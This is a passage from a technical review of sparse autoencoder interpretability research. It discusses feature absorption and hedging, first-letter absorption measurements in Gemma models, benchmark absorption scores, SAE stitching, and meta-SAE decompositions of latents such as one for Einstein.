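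One proof concerns patterns in which a single latent covers several features, such as every breed of dog. It shows that if an encoder can produce such a pattern, an encoder can also produce one in which some breed, such as the border collie, leaves the group and gets its own latent. Patterns of this second kind, with at least one latent still covering several features, have partial minima at which training can get stuck. The result also applies to transcoders and to crosscoders (sparse dictionaries trained on several layers or models at once), but it does not establish how often training stops at such a point. If absorption happens because training gets stuck, better optimisation should help, whereas if absorption lowers the loss, as in the earlier derivation, better optimisation should produce more of it.

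An SAE can also learn neither the correct features nor the absorbing solution. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. The share of features in parent–child pairs ranged from none to all, and with none, about eight features were present at once. No SAE recovered the full set of features, and none learned a latent that combined two features in the way absorption requires. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but for a typical true feature, the closest latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the setting, while a match required 0.95. The latents were also active 10 to 28 times as often as the true features.

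In one of the settings, Plascencia found that doubling the length of training made almost no difference, and neither did a more standard training procedure. But the SAEs also failed when no features were nested, so the result is better evidence about SAE training on crowded data than about hierarchies. The plain ReLU design with an L1 penalty may be part of the problem. On a benchmark of 1,000 artificial features, Tang and colleagues found that this design recovered none of them, while a TopK autoencoder recovered about 85%. The loss calculation therefore describes a pressure on training whose effect is visible only if training finds recognisable features.

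### Too few latents: feature hedging

In the worked example, the dictionary has a latent for each feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies dictionaries that are too narrow for this and reports the opposite error, called feature hedging. A latent for one feature takes on part of the direction of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

They trained an SAE with a single latent on two features with the same frequencies as in the worked example. Ideally, the latent would represent only the parent, but the learned latent also contained the child's direction, at about a quarter of the parent's strength.

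Reconstruction error explains that proportion. Suppose the latent reads and writes along the same direction. If that direction is p, the latent recovers none of the child, and the expected squared error is 0.05. If it is p + 0.24c, scaled to length one, the latent adds a little of the child when only the parent is present, but recovers part of the child when both are. The expected error falls to about 0.038, the lowest possible with a single direction. A stronger sparsity penalty did not remove the mixture, because the child occurs only when the latent is already active.

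Hedging can also occur between correlated features that don't form a hierarchy. When the second feature was more likely to appear with the first, the single latent mixed the two only when the penalty was weak. When the second was less likely to appear with the first, the latent included a negative amount of the second at any penalty strength. An SAE with two latents learned the correct features in both cases, but for a parent and child, adding the second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

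The two errors differ in how they change the parent latent's encoder. Hedging adds some of the child feature to both the encoder and the decoder, so the two still match. Absorption subtracts the child from the encoder but leaves the decoder unchanged. This may explain why forcing the encoder and decoder to share weights has had mixed results. Sharing removed absorption in the original toy model, but the follow-up post *Broken Latents* reports that it failed when there were fewer latents than features.

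To look for hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, the movement was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as dictionaries grew, but was still above the random level at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, when a new latent for style sheets in web pages was added, the old latent that changed most along its direction was one for the HTML attribute "rel", which is often used in links to style sheets.

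A researcher therefore cannot avoid absorption just by choosing a small dictionary. With fewer latents, the parent latent is less likely to fail to fire on some instances of its feature, but more likely to include parts of other features.

### A second meaning of "absorption"

*HiPACE*, a later paper by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), uses "absorption" for something close to the reverse. It examines when several children collapse into a shared parent direction, so that a dictionary has a latent for fruit but none for apples, bananas or pears. In its model, each child has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the shared parent direction, rᵢ is specific to the child, and α sets how distinct the children are. The directions v and rᵢ have length one and are perpendicular. When k children are present, the activation is kv plus α times the sum of their specific directions.

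The loss here is the squared error plus λ for each active latent. A dictionary with a latent for each child rebuilds the activation exactly at a cost of λk. A dictionary with only the parent latent pays λ, plus an error of α²k for the missing details. The costs are equal at

λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

and above this boundary the parent latent alone is cheaper. With α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 for two children and about 0.33 for four. If only one child is present at a time, there is no boundary, and the child latent is always cheaper.

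Below the boundary, the dictionary with the lower loss is one that Chanin and colleagues would call absorbing, because each child latent includes the parent direction v and there is no separate parent latent. A dictionary that kept the parent and child-specific directions apart would need k + 1 active latents for a perfect reconstruction, so its loss would always be λ higher. A stronger penalty produces more absorption in the sense of *HiPACE* by removing child latents, whereas in the toy model it produced more by stopping the parent latent from firing. Because the two meanings differ, results that use one cannot confirm or refute claims that use the other.

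The evidence for the boundary itself is uneven. In artificial data, the predicted switch came within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings, but this test compared the calculated losses of the same two dictionaries. When the researchers trained SAEs, the results came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In Pythia-160m, a small open language model, their preregistered test gave a correlation of +0.41, although the theory predicted a clearly negative one. They traced this to the varying sizes of the word families and developed a new measure, which gave −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers on held-out families. They also argue that hedging cannot explain their results, because the encoder and decoder of the relevant latents match closely. But hedging as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso describe it also leaves the two matched, so this check does not rule it out.

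### What a gap implies about the model

In the toy experiments, the researchers built the data so that the parent's direction is present at full strength whenever the child's is, so the gap exists only in the SAE. The training objective is enough to create this gap when features form a hierarchy. A general latent's failure to fire on an instance therefore doesn't show that the model fails to represent the property there. Similarly, a dictionary without nested latents is no evidence that the model lacks nested features, since the loss would remove such latents anyway.

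A gap in a latent's firing does not by itself imply a feature hierarchy. In a real language model, a latent might miss an instance because the model does not represent the property there, or because the latent's label is too broad. To attribute the gap to absorption, researchers need to show that the activation contains the property and that a more specific latent supplies it.

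## How often is a general feature absorbed in real language models?

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model by studying a property they could check on every input, the first letter of a word.

### A property with known answers

A language model receives "dog" as a single token with an identifying number, not as letters, so any information it has about the token's spelling comes from training. Researchers can look up the first letter of every token in the vocabulary, so they don't have to judge whether a latent should have fired, as they would for a property like "mathematics". First letters also form the kind of hierarchy that favours absorption, because the word "short" always starts with S.

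To make Gemma-2-2B use this knowledge, Chanin and colleagues wrote prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unfinished line about another word. The model gives the right first letter for most tokens regardless of length, although it gets worse at spelling out whole tokens as they get longer. The researchers recorded the activation at the word in the unfinished line, before the model answers. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the tokens and kept the rest for testing.

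They then applied more than 200 dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Most of the analysis uses the dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder row was closest to the probe's direction. Usually one or two latents stood out, and another selection method gave nearly the same results.

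No dictionary's first-letter latents classified words as well as the probes did. Their average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best L0 differed between letters.

The latents influenced the model's answers. The researchers set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and activated the latent for a different letter. With the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, this often changed the answer to the new letter. But the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Such exceptions are expected if a different latent supplied the first letter of some words.

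### The missing S in "short"

In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 is the "starts with S" latent. In a prompt containing several words that start with S, it fired on all of them except "short", even though the probe detects the S in "short" and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085 fired on "short" instead. It responds to variants of that word, such as "SHORT", so a label based on its activating passages would not mention spelling.

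The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the words it fires on. A latent's contribution along the probe's direction is its activation multiplied by this cosine, so latent 1085 adds about as much of "starts with S" to the reconstruction of "short" as latent 6510 adds for other words.

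In the toy model, the parent feature made up half of the absorbing latent's direction, measured by squared length. Here the share is 0.12², or about 1.4%, and the rest presumably represents other facts about "short". A researcher who examined latent 1085 alone would have little reason to connect it with the letter S.

To test whether this small component matters, Chanin and colleagues ablated each active latent in turn. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back to its output, so that the model's answer changed only when they altered a latent. They measured the logit of the correct letter (the model's score for it as the next token) minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. For comparison, when the gap between two tokens' logits falls by 6, the odds of the first over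 the second fall by a factor of about 400.

The researchers then repeated the ablation after removing the probe's direction from latent 1085, so the ablation took away everything the latent contributes except its S component. The large effect disappeared, which means the model's answer depended on the 1.4% of the latent that points along the probe.

The model's later layers take the activation as input, not the SAE's latents. The activation for "short" contains the S direction, and the model needs it to answer correctly, as it does for other S words. The only difference is in the dictionary, which assigns the S component of "short" to another latent. This is good evidence that the model represents the first letter of "short" and uses it while latent 6510 is inactive. It does not settle whether "starts with S" is one of the units the model computes with.

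### From one case to a rate

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues first identify the main latents for each letter. A letter can have several, such as separate ones for "l" and "L", which they find with their F1 test for splitting. They then collect the words for which the probe gives the right letter but no main latent fires. For each of these words, they use integrated gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each latent, which is faster than ablating them one by one.

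A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect passes two tests. Its direction must have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and ablating it must reduce the logit difference by at least 1.0 more than ablating any other latent. The rate for a letter is then

absorption rate = absorbed words / words that the probe classifies correctly

If more than 200 words are candidates, the researchers test a random 200 and use the results to estimate the total. Suppose the probe is right about 1,000 words and the main latents miss 300 of them. If 40 of the 200 tested words pass both tests, the researchers estimate that 60 of the 300 missed words are absorbed, which is a rate of 6% of the 1,000 words. The other 240 misses remain unexplained.

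Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but the results do not depend much on the exact values. They expect any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05 to work about equally well, since most absorbing latents score between 0.05 and 0.15. They put the workable range for the lead in ablation effect at 0.5 to 3.0. Comparing the correct letter with the highest-scoring incorrect letter, instead of the average of the others, gave a nearly identical curve and slightly higher rates.

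Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0, which is expected if latents for individual words absorb first letters to reduce the number of active latents. The rate also varied widely between letters, and a letter that was often absorbed in one dictionary could be largely unaffected in another. Absorption occurred even in first-letter latents with high recall.

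In a replication titled *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák measured first-letter absorption in Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The rate averaged 3.2% and ranged from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445. A researcher could therefore nearly eliminate absorption by letting hundreds of latents fire at once, but first-letter latents in such dictionaries have low precision.

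Chanin and colleagues also trained their own L1-penalized SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Llama 3.2 1B from Meta and Qwen2 0.5B from Alibaba. They found absorption in both, so absorption is not limited to Gemma or to the JumpReLU design.

These rates count each word in the vocabulary once, however often it occurs in text. Common words are more likely to have their own latents, and absorbing a common word reduces the sparsity penalty more. First-letter latents may therefore fail to activate when they should on a larger share of running text than these rates indicate, though these measurements can't confirm that.

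### Where the ablation measure fails

The rate probably underestimates absorption even among the words it covers. It excludes words where a main latent fires weakly, as in the toy model's partial absorption, and words where several latents share the absorbed direction so that none has a dominant effect. Chanin and colleagues report cases of partial absorption in Gemma Scope in which both the main latent and the absorbing latent affected the spelling answer.

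The measure also stops working in later layers. Around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, attention copies the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. After that, ablating a latent at the word has little effect on the answer, whatever the latent represents. Chanin and colleagues therefore reported rates only for layers 0 to 17. They think absorption continues in later layers, but their method cannot test this.

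The measured rate also depends on how well the model performs the task. When Dvořák made the prompts less helpful, so that first-letter accuracy fell from 97% to 53%, the rate fell from 3.0% to 1.1%, even though the dictionary was the same. If a model isn't using a word's first letter to answer, ablating the latent that supplies the letter can't affect the answer much. A low rate can therefore mean that the dictionary is good or that the model is bad at the task, so it is risky to compare rates between models of different ability.

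### A score for every layer and architecture

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, replaced ablation with a geometric measure. It uses the same first-letter task and the same way of finding the main latents, but asks which latents supply the probe's direction in the reconstruction. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents along that direction, and A the total contribution of the latents that count as absorbing. If M is smaller than the amount of the direction in the model's activation, the score for the word is

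absorption score = A / (A + M)

and otherwise it is zero. The final score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. If the main latents are silent and another latent supplies the whole direction, as with "short", the word scores 1. If the main latents contribute 6 units and the absorbing latents 3, it scores one third, whereas the ablation measure would count no absorption at all because a main latent fired.

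This score works in every layer, and it includes partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once. Karvonen and colleagues found that in some SAEs, most cases involved at least one of these patterns. The original rate could therefore miss most of the absorption in those SAEs.

However, the score has the opposite weakness, because it can register absorption where none has occurred. The published settings count every latent outside the main set as absorbing if it overlaps positively with the probe, however slightly. Directions in a crowded space overlap slightly by chance. If the main latents contribute 9 units and many unrelated latents happen to add 1 unit between them, the word scores 0.1 even though nothing has absorbed its first letter. The score is therefore more useful for ranking dictionaries than for measuring how often absorption occurs.

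Karvonen and colleagues used it to compare absorption in seven SAE architectures on Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The plain ReLU design with an L1 penalty had the most absorption. All the newer designs had less, but their ranking on absorption differed from their ranking on reconstruction quality. For example, a design that gradually changes its sparsity penalty during training consistently had less absorption than a "gated" design, which reconstructed activations more accurately. Selecting an SAE by reconstruction error and sparsity alone may therefore mean choosing one with more absorption.

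Wider dictionaries had more absorption in every architecture, although the increase was small for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. Width may not be the only cause, because all the dictionaries trained on the same 500 million tokens, so each latent in a wide dictionary had fewer examples to learn from. But the researchers saw the same trend in Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million latents, which they compared in three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

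The trends were different in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this model represents spelling and the other tested properties less robustly. If so, a test of its first-letter latents partly measures whether the model represents first letters at all.

### Does absorption occur outside spelling?

Nearly all measurements of absorption use first-letter features, and a reader of the summary post by Chanin and colleagues worried that spelling might be too odd to generalise from. Someone replied that they expected absorption wherever a common feature occurs together with rarer ones. For instance, a latent for nouns might fail to fire on "dogs" because the latent for dogs already includes the noun direction. The loss calculation supports this prediction, since it depends only on how often features occur together, not on what they mean.

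Dvořák tested for absorption on a few properties that are easy to check from the text of a token. Last letters gave results similar to first letters. The only other property with enough examples was whether a word starts with a capital letter, and there the two ways of measuring absorption disagreed. The version of the geometric measure he used, which checks for a single dominant latent outside the main set, flagged 12% of 130 candidate words, compared with 3% for a random direction. The ablation measure found no absorption in 727 candidates in Gemma-2-2B or in 273 in Gemma-2-9B.

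Poor performance does not explain the zero absorption rate for capitalised words. Gemma-2-9B identified them with 91% accuracy, and at similar accuracy the ablation measure gave absorption rates of 1.7% to 3.5% for first letters. The measure can also detect absorption in the same layer of Gemma-2-9B, where it gave a rate of 4.5% for first letters.

Dvořák concludes that the geometric measure reports too much absorption for this property. He suggests that the dictionary spreads capitalisation across several latents, perhaps through hedging, and that the model relies on none of them as a substitute. But if several latents shared the absorbed direction, ablating any one of them might change the answer too little for the ablation measure to count it. The zero is therefore evidence only against absorption by a single latent, as in the case of "short". The 12% figure is also only slightly above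 the random baseline, and the comparison covers one property, one family of models and one kind of SAE.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), a broader audit of SAEBench, does not resolve the disagreement. It examines the benchmark's general measures of quality but excludes the absorption score because that score diagnoses one specific failure.

Absorption is harder to measure for more abstract properties, mainly because there are no known answers to check against. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent that appears to track deception. It might fail to fire in many deceptive cases because more specific latents fire instead. But no vocabulary list shows which texts are deceptive, so nobody can calculate an absorption rate for this latent as they can for the letter S.

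### Do latents fire on texts like their own examples?

Researchers can test a latent without known answers by using new texts that resemble the ones that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires and asked it to write 10 similar ones. For a latent that responds to watermelons, the model would write new sentences about watermelons. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

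The researchers had the language model write passages directly from examples, without a label for the latent. If a passage written from a label fails to activate the latent, either the latent is unreliable or the label is wrong, and the test cannot show which. Passages written from examples avoid this problem, provided that they resemble the examples. To check this, human judges compared 62 passages that had failed to activate their latents with the original examples. They rated only one unrelated and 79% indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for passages that did activate the latent.

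Tian and colleagues applied the test to a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 1 million latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most latents scored well, but of 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. So a latent with a convincing label may not fire reliably, even on texts much like those the label was based on. Across all the latents tested, the correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

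Tian and colleagues treat absorption as one cause of low sensitivity among others, so low sensitivity alone does not establish absorption. The test can also miss absorption that affects few cases. A latent that fails to fire on 5% of relevant texts still has about a 60% chance of firing on all 10 new passages (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) and receiving a perfect score.

Even so, sensitivity changes with the dictionary in the same way as first-letter absorption. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of about 1 million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. At a given width, latents were more sensitive when L0 was higher. Both trends remained after the researchers accounted for how often each latent fires. They also found lower sensitivity in wider dictionaries across the seven SAEBench architectures, including Matryoshka SAEs.

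These averages cover only latents that fired often enough to supply 15 examples from 2 million tokens, and that still fired on at least 90% of their examples after those were shortened to about 20 tokens. These requirements excluded 51% of latents in the dictionaries with about 65,000 and 79% in those with about 1 million. The averages therefore describe common latents that need little context, and the decline with width could be larger or smaller among the rarer latents that make up most of a very large dictionary.

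## Are the features of a larger dictionary simpler parts or new combinations?

Wider dictionaries reconstruct the model's activations more accurately, even though their latents miss more of the cases that their labels cover. To find out where the extra accuracy comes from, Leask and colleagues moved latents between dictionaries of different sizes, then broke the latents of a large dictionary into parts.

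Most of this work used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. The smallest had 768 latents, and each later one had twice as many as the one before, up to 98,304. All eight had the same sparsity penalty, and their L0 ranged from 35 to 44. The mean squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 in the smallest to 1.14 in the largest. The same comparison was repeated on two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, to check that the results were not specific to GPT-2.

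### Stitching latents into a smaller dictionary

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its active latents, so a researcher can add a latent from one dictionary to another and see whether the reconstruction gets closer to the activation. Leask and colleagues call this SAE stitching.

If the added latent supplies something that the smaller dictionary leaves out, the error falls. If the smaller dictionary already supplies it, the sum includes it twice and the error rises. Let r be the part of the activation that the smaller dictionary fails to reconstruct, and suppose the added latent fires at strength f along a direction d of length one. The squared error changes from ‖r‖² to

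‖r − fd‖² = ‖r‖² − 2f(r·d) + f²

which is lower only if r·d is greater than f/2. In other words, adding the latent helps only if the smaller dictionary was missing more than half of what the latent contributes.

Leask and colleagues added each latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary separately to the 768-latent one. The latents that lowered the error tended to have no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, while those that raised it usually had one. Cosine similarity between decoder directions could therefore help predict a latent's effect without adding it. They call a latent "novel" if its similarity to every direction in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7, and a "reconstruction latent" otherwise.

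They chose the 0.7 threshold by inspecting the results, but a simple case gives almost the same number. Suppose the activation is exactly fd, and the smaller dictionary has only one relevant latent, whose direction has a cosine similarity of c with d. The reconstruction is best when this latent fires at fc, which leaves a residual r with r·d = f(1 − c²). That is more than f/2 when c is below about 0.71. For the Gemma Scope dictionaries, however, the threshold that worked was 0.4, possibly because several latents in the smaller dictionary can combine to produce a direction that none of them matches closely.

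Of the 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) were novel. Adding them all to the smaller dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%, roughly half the difference between the two dictionaries. Variation between training runs cannot explain most of the novel latents, because 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 in another dictionary of the same size.

One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure" and has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary. When this latent is active, the larger dictionary's error is 0.29 higher than when it is inactive, while the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern on average across the 657 novel latents. So some of the smaller dictionary's error comes from information it lacks altogether, not just from imprecision in what it does represent. The smaller dictionary is therefore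 incomplete and can't be a canonical set of units.

Stitching step by step from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 showed that each dictionary along the way lacked information that the next one supplied. But stitching cannot show that any dictionary is complete, since an even larger one might add more.

For the reconstruction latents, Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each group of linked latents as a whole. The swaps had a mixed effect on the error but almost always lowered L0, because the larger dictionary represents the same information with fewer active latents. Some groups showed ordinary splitting, where one latent in the smaller dictionary was linked to two narrower ones in the larger. In others, one latent in the larger dictionary was linked to several in the smaller one, a pattern Bricken and colleagues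 had also seen. This suggests that the larger dictionary's latent combines them.

### Blue squares

Leask and colleagues illustrate such combinations with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger dictionary could have a latent for each of the nine combinations, so that a blue square would activate only one.

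The nine latents add no information, but they halve the number of active latents. An L1 penalty also favours them, for the same reason it favours absorption. But absorption depends on one feature implying another, whereas colour and shape can be independent.

The size of the dictionary limits how many combinations can have their own latents. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, there are 40 basic latents but 400 combinations. A researcher who trains a larger dictionary to find simpler parts may therefore get more combinations instead.

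A "blue square" latent can still have an accurate label, because everything that activates it is a blue square. In a 2024 post about their early experiments, Bart, Michael and Patrick therefore distinguish a latent with a single clear meaning from one that cannot be divided. Testing how well a label predicts when a latent fires can show only that the latent has a single clear meaning.

### Taking latents apart with a second autoencoder

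If the latents in a large dictionary are combinations, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. It approximates each decoder direction dᵢ as a sum of a few directions from a smaller dictionary:

dᵢ ≈ b + a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + …

Here b is a learned offset, m₁, m₂, … are the directions of the "meta-latents", and a₁, a₂, … are their strengths, most of which are zero.

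They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 directions of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. About four meta-latents were active for each direction, so each meta-latent was active for about 85 directions on average. The meta-SAE therefore had to learn parts that many directions share instead of storing each direction separately. It explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

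Their best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. Bart and colleagues list its six meta-latents, most of which resemble latents in a dictionary of 3,072 latents trained directly on GPT-2's activations:

| Meta-latent in the Einstein direction | Strength | Similar latent in the 3,072-latent dictionary | Its cosine similarity with Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | Science and scientists | 0.39 |
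| Prominent figures | 0.30 | Prominent figures | 0.37 |
| Astronomical terms | 0.25 | Astronomical terms | 0.30 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | Germany and Germans | 0.31 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | None among the closest six | – |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | None among the closest six | – |

The parts are plausible, but they include electricity and not relativity, for which Einstein is better known. Bart and colleagues suggest that the meta-SAE lacks a part for relativity because the concept is rarer. The part for a capital E fits the earlier evidence on absorption, in which the latent for "short" included a small amount of the direction for words that start with S.

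Unlike colour and shape, some of these properties are implied by the whole. Every reference to Einstein is also a reference to a scientist and a famous person, so the Einstein latent can absorb the directions for scientists and fame. The latent's direction would then be a mixture even if the model had a feature for Einstein as well as features for scientists and fame.

Bart and colleagues also used this method to study splitting, training another meta-SAE on the directions of all eight GPT-2 dictionaries together. In the dictionary of 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" had one active meta-latent, for speaking. In the next larger dictionary, it had split into seven latents, most of which combined the speaking meta-latent with others. For example, the latent for "talk" at the start of a sentence also had a meta-latent for imperative verbs. This fits Till's reading of splitting, which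 predicts that narrow latents are made from broad parts. But Bart and colleagues point out that directions from the smaller dictionaries recur at several sizes. These directions therefore appeared more often in the meta-SAE's training data and were more likely to get their own meta-latents.

To measure how well the decompositions make sense in general, Leask and colleagues used a language model to describe the latents and meta-latents. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, they gave the model the descriptions of the latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

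This test is fairly easy, because the four wrong options described random latents. Knowing that a latent has something to do with science and Germany is enough to choose Einstein over rugby. The test is also somewhat circular, because the language model described each meta-latent from the latents that use it, which could include the one it later had to identify. The result shows that a latent's meta-latents are related to it, but doesn't establish that they are the right parts to divide it into.

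### Are the parts the model's own?

A meta-SAE is also trained to use few active entries, so it has the same bias towards combinations as the SAE it takes apart. Bart and colleagues acknowledge that meta-latents may be common combinations of still simpler parts. They also note that a meta-SAE as large as the original dictionary would relearn the original latents. The number of parts in "Einstein" therefore depends on the dictionary size and sparsity the researcher chooses, as do the latents.

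The meta-SAE also leaves almost 45% of the variance unexplained, so it cannot show that the Einstein direction is only a combination of "German", "scientist" and "famous". The direction may also contain something specific to Einstein, or further parts that the meta-SAE missed. If the six meta-latent directions had length one and were at right angles to one another, they would account for only about 37% of the squared length of the Einstein direction.

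The Einstein latent also shows a weakness in the shortcut used for stitching. No latent in the 3,072-latent dictionary has a cosine similarity above 0.39 with it, so it counts as novel under the 0.7 threshold, even though it is the standard example of a combination. An equal mixture of n directions at right angles has a similarity of 1/√n with each, which is 0.71 for two parts but 0.58 for three. The novel latents may therefore include many combinations of three or more old ones. When adding such a latent lowers the error, the small dictionary's reconstruction was missing something, but the dictionary may have had latents for all the parts and failed to activate them together.

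We would also expect shared parts if the model had a separate unit for Einstein. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that models store features with similar effects in similar directions. A unit for Einstein might then lie close to units for other physicists and for Germany, because they make some of the same words more likely. A meta-SAE would decompose these overlapping directions into shared parts. It describes how the directions are arranged, and that arrangement could come from a combination of basic units or from a group of similar ones. Researchers also choose which dictionary to treat as basic. Peng and colleagues instead decompose latents from small dictionaries into latents from a large one.

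At least some of the structure that dictionary directions share comes from how the dictionary was trained. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained meta-SAEs on the directions of ordinary and Matryoshka dictionaries. At the largest size, 36,864 latents, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance for the ordinary dictionary and 42% for the Matryoshka one. The gap widened with size because the directions in ordinary dictionaries shared more structure as the dictionaries grew, while the amount shared in Matryoshka dictionaries stayed about the same.

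Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to remove that structure by training an SAE and a meta-SAE in alternation and penalising the SAE for every direction that the meta-SAE could reconstruct easily. In GPT-2 Large, this reduced the average correlation between the firing of different latents by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248. However, reconstruction error rose by 9.3%, and only 51.6% of latents scored higher for interpretability than their counterparts in an ordinary SAE.

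The penalty often produced narrower latents. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, it replaced a latent for "cookies" with one for the food and two for the files that websites store. When Levinson made the penalty stronger, the correlations in GPT-2 Large rose instead of falling. He suggests that a strong penalty forces directions apart even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data. He also says that "Einstein" may be a good use of a dictionary entry even if it can be divided.

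Interventions can test whether the model responds to the parts. Bart and colleagues switched off the GPT-2 dictionary latent for Tokyo and activated the one for Paris instead. In sentences about Tokyo, the model then gave France, French, Europe and the euro higher probability than the correct answers. They then made a smaller change, removing three meta-latents from the Tokyo direction and adding one from Paris that represents features of words in Romance languages. The model still gave French and the euro higher probability than the correct answers, but it now placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

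This is more precise than replacing the whole latent, but the separation was not clean. Before the change, the model gave "Japan" over 300 times the probability of "France" as the completion of the sentence about Tokyo's country. Afterwards, the ratio was less than three. Bart and colleagues found the successful changes by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, and some are hard to explain. For example, one meta-latent that moved Tokyo to France represents the letters "us". As with ablation, even a successful edit does not show that the model computes with the edited part.

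The evidence is also narrow. Leask and colleagues studied only two models, decomposed latents from only one of them, and did not examine dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. They showed that many latents in one large dictionary can be approximately decomposed into interpretable parts. A latent with a clear label can therefore be divisible, but this result does not identify the model's basic units.

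### Hidden meanings and duplicates among the busiest latents

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) ask what properties a set of latents needs for researchers to explain a model's behaviour by crediting each latent with part of it. They call a suitable set a basis of "atomic interpretable units". For them, a unit is atomic if the explanation treats it as basic, so a latent for Einstein could qualify in an explanation at the level of individual people. Leask and colleagues use a stricter sense, in which an atomic unit has no smaller parts.

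The framework has five requirements. Each latent should stand for one concept, each concept should have only one latent, every concept should have a latent, and no latent should go unused. These four amount to a one-to-one match between latents and concepts. Fifth, few latents should be active on any one input, so that a person can follow the explanation. If a dictionary has fewer latents than concepts, it must leave concepts out or give some latents several meanings. If it has more, it must leave latents unused or give some concepts several latents.

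Most evaluations of these requirements average over all latents equally. Zhang and Wang argue that this hides problems, because a few latents account for much of the activity. They define a latent's dominance as its average share of the total activation on an input. The dictionaries they examined had thousands of latents, but the ten that fire most often supplied 7.8% of the total in the typical SAE and over 30% in some.

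Zhang and Wang measured whether latents have one meaning by giving a language model a latent's label and three passages on which the latent had low, medium and high activation, then asking it to order the passages by activation. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six. They applied this and other tests to more than 600 SAEs. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average, and the rest scored 64.1%.

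The difference is small and appeared in 65% of the SAEs. It was not significant for two of the seven architectures, gated and JumpReLU. A low score could also mean that the language model wrote a poor label, but Zhang and Wang found the same tendency in 210 SAEs trained on artificial data, where they knew the concepts and did not need a language model. Dominance measures a latent's share of the SAE's activity, not its effect on the model's output, so the result does not establish that the latents most important to the model have the least clear meanings.

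Dominant latents were also more often near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter appeared in such pairs 1.64 times as often as expected from its share of the active latents.

Near-duplicate latents can be useful in an SAE if they fire in different places. Zhang and Wang call this "feature sharding". For example, several latents might all add the direction for colour, but each fires only when colour occurs in a particular context. The encoder combines colour with the context, while the decoder adds only colour. This differs from the "blue square" latent, whose decoder direction contains both blue and square.

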